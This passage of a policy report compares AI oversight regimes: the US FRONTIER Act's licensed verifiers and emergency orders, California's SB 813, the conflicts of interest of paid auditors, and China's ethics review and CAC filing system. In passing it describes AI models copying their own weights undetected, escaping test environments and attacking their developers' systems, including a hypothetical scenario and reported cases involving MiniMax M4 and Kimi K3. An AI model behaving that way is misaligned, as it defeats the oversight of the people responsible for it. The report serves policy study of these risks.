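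If the verifier finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about it. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. A company that refused access or failed to respond would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no penalty for carrying on after a bad verdict. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, although the clause that allows this may refer to verifiers' failings rather than developers'.

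The scheme would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If the first licence followed three months later, companies would have until late November 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029. If Anthropic kept up the pace of its 2026 releases, it would have finished about five more versions of its best model by then.

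### From a dangerous finding to an order

Suppose the scheme is running and Alder's developer plans to release the model in a week. The verifier discovers that agents using Alder can copy its weights to outside computers without setting off an alarm. In the table, the commerce secretary responds to the verifier's warning at once, and every other step takes as long as the bill allows.

| Day | What happens | Who decides |
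|---|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier concludes that Alder poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The verifier |
| 3 | The verifier reaches its 72-hour limit and refers the matter to the commerce secretary, who suspends Alder with a provisional order | The secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary |
| 13 | The developer asks for a hearing | The developer |
| 43 | The developer gets a ruling on its objections | The secretary, who may let a hearing officer conduct the hearing |
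| 48 | The provisional order expires, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order | The secretary |
| After a final order | The developer can challenge the order in court | A federal judge in Washington |
| 138 | The final order expires, unless the secretary renews it after a new finding | The secretary |

The order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It could also apply to modified versions of Alder and to later models trained largely on its answers. The secretary would have to explain the basis for the order, state what would end it and notify Congress within three days.

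The outcome depends on judgements by the verifier and the secretary. If the verifier thought the danger was serious but not imminent, the 72-hour rule would not apply. The verifier would have seven days to report that its earlier approval no longer held, and the developer could release Alder in the meantime. If the verifier did refer the matter, the secretary would have no deadline for responding and could decide to do nothing.

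The bill licenses the people who check AI companies, but it doesn't require anyone outside a company to make a decision before a release. Alder's developer must publish its own report on the model by release day, but nobody has to approve it, and the developer can sell the model unless the secretary intervenes.

These rules would have improved the handling of Fable 5 in some ways. Howard Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic how to get the model back on the market. But a provisional order could last 45 days before a court could review it, except on constitutional grounds, whereas the Fable 5 order lasted only 18 days. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated reason was the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary might avoid the new procedure by citing that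 risk.

A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, or about 7 percent of daily revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which would probably be a stronger deterrent.

### An office without a budget

The Under Secretary would have to write the rules, license the verifiers, read their reports, review incidents and advise on emergency orders. Yet the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives creates this post in a single line of its definitions. It authorises no money or special hiring powers for the office, and its only fee would cover the cost of registering developers. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but the new version removes that funding and does not mention CAISI.

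Congress could fund the office separately, but the Under Secretary would still have only 180 days to write several sets of rules. The commerce secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, so the person supervising the verifiers would depend heavily on one member of the cabinet.

This weakness matters more because the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. King describes the clause as overriding new state laws, so its effect on existing ones may be unclear. If Congress passed the bill without funding the office, the bill could replace New York's experienced financial regulator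 with an official who had hardly any staff.

States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it, and their attorneys general could sue developers under the federal law. The earlier draft restricted states more, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing those restrictions. According to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the new bill, prefers uniform national standards to different standards in each state.

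The bill's supporters include Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. Fathom likes the combination of one public standard, competing verifiers and licences the government can revoke. King also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the earlier draft "net-negative as written" but the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

In September the bill was awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and it appears to have gone no further by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though members can reintroduce it.

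### California's voluntary scheme

Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for certifying verifiers and procedures for suspending or removing them. This deadline applies only to the rules, so the first verifier could be certified later.

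Certification means that the agency recognises an auditor's expertise in assessing AI risks, not that the state endorses any model the auditor has examined. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require companies to hire a verifier before building or releasing a model. If a certified verifier told Alder's developer that Alder was dangerous, the developer could release it anyway. SB 813 would not require the verifier to warn the state, because the verifier's annual report covers its methods, funding and independence, not its findings about particular companies.

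An early version of the bill gave companies a strong incentive to take part. If a certified model hurt someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped this presumption, so an audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case. The change fits a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

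It also weakened companies' reasons for paying a verifier. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom expects companies to gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity", but California's law now offers little of that clarity. Participants at an event described in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* acknowledged that industry demand was still too weak and that the market had not yet appeared at scale.

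Some firms are already entering the market for private verification. Desai reports that the American accountants' professional body now offers a standard security audit combined with technical tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. That is twice as often as the FRONTIER Act would require.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits of the developers its law covers. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this requirement as the law's main difference from those of California and New York.

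### When the company pays the checker

Under SB 813, a company may pay its verifier at market rates. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to "retain" a verifier, which probably means paying it. A verifier that gives an unfavorable report could therefore lose its client. King expects competition to improve the work because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, but developers also have little reason to want a strict one.

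The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* treats credit rating agencies as the closest comparison to licensed private verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. According to the official US inquiry, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. The ratings failed partly because the banks paid for them and partly because the agencies did not foresee how far house prices would fall.

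An older case isolates the effect of payment better. Moody's began charging the issuers of bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred among bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had more to gain from being generous.

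Financial auditing is a more encouraging example. Companies have long paid their own auditors, yet *Financial Assurance*, from the Commerce Department's NTIA, describes the American system as relatively effective. But that system has other safeguards. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors' work, and investors can sue auditors who carelessly miss a fraud.

The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers much more protection from lawsuits. After an AI catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, because no private firm could pay for such a disaster and few would accept the work if they had to. But this protection removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful, so the other safeguards would have to be stronger.

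### How to make verifiers more independent

SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result of an assessment. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for annual auditors but leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. A fixed fee is a sensible minimum, but it does not remove the pressure on a verifier that fears losing next year's contract.

As a stronger remedy, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems.

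But disasters are rare, so a lenient verifier might go undetected for years. If careless verification raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 100, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe over the next ten years. The government would have to find the carelessness another way, such as by repeating the verifier's tests. The bill lets the Under Secretary order another assessment to check a finding, but an office with few technical staff might not know which findings to doubt.

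The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms could do the work. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the number of largest accounting firms from five to four. In 2005 prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought they did so partly because they feared losing another big firm.

Another remedy is to stop companies from choosing their verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund their work through an industry fee and assign them to companies. Like an ethics committee assigned by a public body, an auditor would not have to please a company to keep getting work.

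Good evidence for a similar arrangement comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than those chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so assigning auditors might not have been enough by itself. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than checking a verifier's estimate of the chance that Alder will escape control.

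Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a clearinghouse, an industry fund run by an independent nonprofit with published criteria for assessors. Pooling the money reduces any one company's power. If five companies contributed equally, one that left would take 20 percent of the funding, whereas a verifier with a single client could lose all its income. But the main weakness is that companies could opt out of the fee. They could threaten to leave together, and only a compulsory fee would prevent that.

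The clearinghouse would also have to stay independent. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence, yet the clearinghouse it proposes would involve direct government oversight. A president could try to influence which auditor examined a favoured company. The Council on Foreign Relations discusses an alternative based on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, where public governors must outnumber industry representatives. Critics worry that even there, the public governors' interests can change over time and draw the board away from its public purpose.

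Any such body would also have to decide what independence means. King expects former engineers from AI companies to set up some of the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act focuses on independence from the AI industry, but Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. Excluding everyone with either connection would leave very few qualified people. Assigning the same auditors to several companies would make better use of them, but an auditor who leaked secrets or was recruited by a foreign government would then do more damage.

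Congress has considered assigning checkers before. In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would choose which agency rated complex securities, but the final law only told regulators to study the idea, and they never adopted it. Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act so that the Under Secretary assigned each developer a licensed verifier and collected the fee, while keeping the bill's legal right of access. It could do this before companies and verifiers have built a business around the present arrangement.

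## China: ethics committees and registration before public release

Chinese rules require a company to get government clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public, which no American or European law does. Clearance is handled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, whose experience comes from controlling what people publish online. Chinese rules also require an ethics committee to approve some AI research before it starts, including work with no human subjects, which an American university board would not review. These committees usually belong to the company or university doing the research.

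### Ethics committees for AI research

China's ethics review rules took effect on 1 December 2023. The South China Morning Post's report on them mentioned He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies and received a three-year prison sentence in 2019, but the rules cover far more than biology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated them into English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

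An organisation must have an ethics committee if it works in fields such as the life sciences, medicine or AI and its research raises sensitive ethical questions. The committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists, experts in ethics and law, both men and women, and people from other organisations. At least five members must attend a normal review, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. The committee generally has 30 days to decide after accepting an application. It can approve the work, ask for changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend or end a project it approved.

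Some work then needs a second review by outside experts. Three of the seven categories on the list concern AI:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk

A provincial authority or a ministry appoints at least five experts, none of whom may have sat on the original committee. Two-thirds of the experts must agree, and the authority generally replies within 30 days. The original committee then makes its final decision based on the experts' opinion.

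Ten government agencies have since issued separate rules for AI, first drafted in 2025. The final text is still labelled a trial and took effect immediately. The copy published by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, is dated 20 March 2026. The rules keep the three AI categories and the 30-day limits. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, reviewers must consider bias, privacy, transparency and whether responsibility can be traced through records. They must also check whether users can control and intervene in the system, and whether the developers have a plan for emergencies. An organisation without a capable committee can use a review centre supervised by the authorities, but the same centre may not carry out both reviews of a project.

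China is still developing this system. In May the industry ministry began a pilot programme in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

Suppose a Chinese company wanted to build Alder, the imaginary frontier model from earlier sections. The company would have to describe its algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users, and assess the risks. If its ethics committee accepted the application on 1 March 2027, and the committee and the experts each took the full 30 days to review it, the experts would reply by 30 April. Those 60 days are about two-fifths of the time between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

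The outside experts might never review Alder, though. Under Article 26 of the AI rules, a project may skip the second review if it is already subject to filing or approval and the regulator checks its ethics as part of that process. For a public chatbot, the exemption would leave the decision to the company's own committee and the CAC.

### Filing a service with the regulator

China's filing rules began before chatbots became popular. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and carry out a security assessment (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended this approach to services that produce text, images and other content for the public.

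A company now has to file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). It also assesses the security of the service. When the national regulator accepts the filing, the service receives a number, which the company must display with the model's name.

A developer that trains, fine-tunes or runs its own copy of a model needs the full filing. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, an application that just sends questions to a model already on file needs only a lighter registration with the local office. Officials call the full procedure a filing, but it works much like a licence because the company needs the regulator to accept it.

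The security assessment includes a standard test in which the developer puts a bank of questions to the model and measures how often its answers are acceptable. The test also measures whether the model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers the ones it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. China finalised national standards for generative AI in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full final text, according to its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*. This makes it difficult for foreign researchers to judge how demanding the test is.

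The number of services on file has grown quickly. The figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for 2025, AppInChina for June 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) for October.

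| Running total at | Services with a full filing | Applications with the lighter registration |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, or about 15 a week. Its announcement doesn't show how many applications the CAC received or refused, how long companies waited, or whether any gave up.

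### Political content and catastrophic risk

The duty to file depends on whether a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, so the rules cover a harmless chatbot with millions of users but not a dangerous model that never reaches the public. The Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or divide the country. They also forbid discrimination, violence and pornography, as many other countries' rules do in some form.

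Political aims also affect ethics review. In its introduction to the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET writes that committees must confirm that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The final rules refer more vaguely to risks to "public order". The three reasons for sending AI work to outside experts include political influence but not hacking or biological weapons.

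Officials have worried about losing control of AI for several years. A safety framework released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 described the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle. A third version, released in September 2026, covers agents and open-source models, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026).

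These frameworks mostly offer guidance, but more specific rules have begun to appear. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July the authorities started building a safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The risks it addresses include data leaks and false answers as well as graver dangers. By November the government was preparing standards to cover AI from development to deployment but had published no timetable, according to *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026).

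| Concern | Where Chinese rules address it | Who checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Interim Measures and the filing | The CAC |
| Bias, privacy and users' control | Ethics review | The organisation's committee, sometimes with outside experts |
| Hacking | Proposed export controls | The commerce ministry, for some transfers abroad |
| Weapons and loss of control | Safety frameworks and guidelines on agents | Nobody, as a stated condition of filing |

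A test built for political content would also work poorly for these last dangers. A pass rate allows for some failures, which is reasonable when a failure means an offensive or politically awkward answer, but a single accurate set of instructions for a pathogen could cause a disaster. A bank of questions also cannot show what an agent will do over several days with access to a company's servers.

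### Internal models and downloadable weights

The Interim Measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If Alder's developer kept the model for its own engineers, it would not have to file. Its ethics committee would still have to approve research that posed ethical risks, so China formally requires a review before training, which California and New York do not. But the reviewers would mostly see plans. Follow-up reviews can be up to a year apart, or six months for work on the experts' list, so a new version could appear between two of them. The project leader must report any change in risk sooner, but can do so only if someone has noticed the change.

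Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them and offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to file that service with regulators, but a user in another country does not. Chinese regulators can therefore control the chatbots that people in China use much more easily than they can control how the same models are used abroad.

In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would address part of this gap. The draft list contains 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure as a reason and said AI must stay under human control. It also wants to control several solar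 manufacturing technologies, which suggests that it is also trying to protect China's industrial lead.

China's proposed export restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion parameters, or weights, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Models whose weights are already public would be exempt, and developers who publish weights in future would get an automatic licence. China's Ministry of Commerce said this would let companies export almost as soon as they report. Selling foreigners access to a model on Chinese servers would not count as a technology export. Until the list is final, companies must register before they transfer ownership of the listed technologies abroad or license them to foreign users, under the ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026).

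For now, the companies themselves have done more to hold back dangerous weights. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, found that its M4 model could break published encryption schemes, escape test environments and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version and reserved them for a few approved Chinese research institutions. M4's 2.7 trillion parameters put it above the proposed limit, but the automatic licence would probably have let MiniMax publish everything. Ma adds that DeepSeek, another leading developer, has adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma's article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible.

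### Expertise, independence and speed

The CAC has processed more than a thousand filings, which must have taught it a lot about how chatbots answer sensitive questions. There is much less public evidence that it can assess the risks of hacking or loss of control. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so an important warning about a Chinese model came from a foreign government's testers. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, and they also envisage independent researchers testing open models. But the government has not proposed giving evaluators permanent access to AI companies, according to the Straits Times.

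An ethics committee depends on the organisation it oversees for staff, offices and money. Under the rules, the organisation must protect the committee's independence and it is unlawful to obstruct a review, but the penalties come from other laws. The outside experts are more independent of the organisation because officials appoint them.

The CAC doesn't need AI companies' money or permission, so it can refuse them more easily than a committee or an invited evaluator can. But it is far less independent of China's leaders, because it also serves as the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission. If a model gave an accurate answer that embarrassed the Party, the CAC would have little freedom to defend it.

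Ethics reviews have clear deadlines, and emergency reviews should generally finish within 72 hours. The CAC's pace is harder to judge without data on waiting times. At 15 filings a week, it probably cannot give each service close to the six weeks that Transluce's staff will spend on OpenAI's tests, unless it has a very large staff or relies mainly on the companies' own assessments.

Chinese regulators also act after release. Mills reports that the CAC penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Courts put some pressure on providers too, but a person harmed by generative AI software generally has to show that the provider was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

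### A fast industry under political control

Supporters of licensing can cite China to answer the claim that requiring approval before release would cripple an AI industry. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that the country had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 2.4 times as many as a year earlier. The regulator completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Chinese models also became good enough that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful.

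China's experience is good evidence that a country can combine compulsory filing with rapid growth. It is weaker evidence about strict safety licensing, because China's filing leaves out internal models and the publication of weights, which account for much of the frontier work. The check may also be fast because it covers little about catastrophic risk. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article critical of Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Companies may have given regulators unpublished assessments, but outsiders cannot check those.

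Critics of licensing can point to the same system as a warning. The government judges chatbots partly on their political answers when deciding which ones to allow the public to use, and it can apply this test to foreign companies too. In November Apple completed a filing to offer its AI features on tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A company that wants access to hundreds of millions of users has a strong reason to train its model to give answers the government will accept, and users may never learn what the model leaves out.

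China controlled the press and the internet long before chatbots existed, but the filing system gave officials a way to apply political censorship to a model before its public release. In other countries, independent courts and a narrow mandate could restrain a licensing agency. Chinese officials could add dangers such as hacking and pathogens to their existing test, and the work on a safety benchmark suggests that they may, but they could still keep the political questions.
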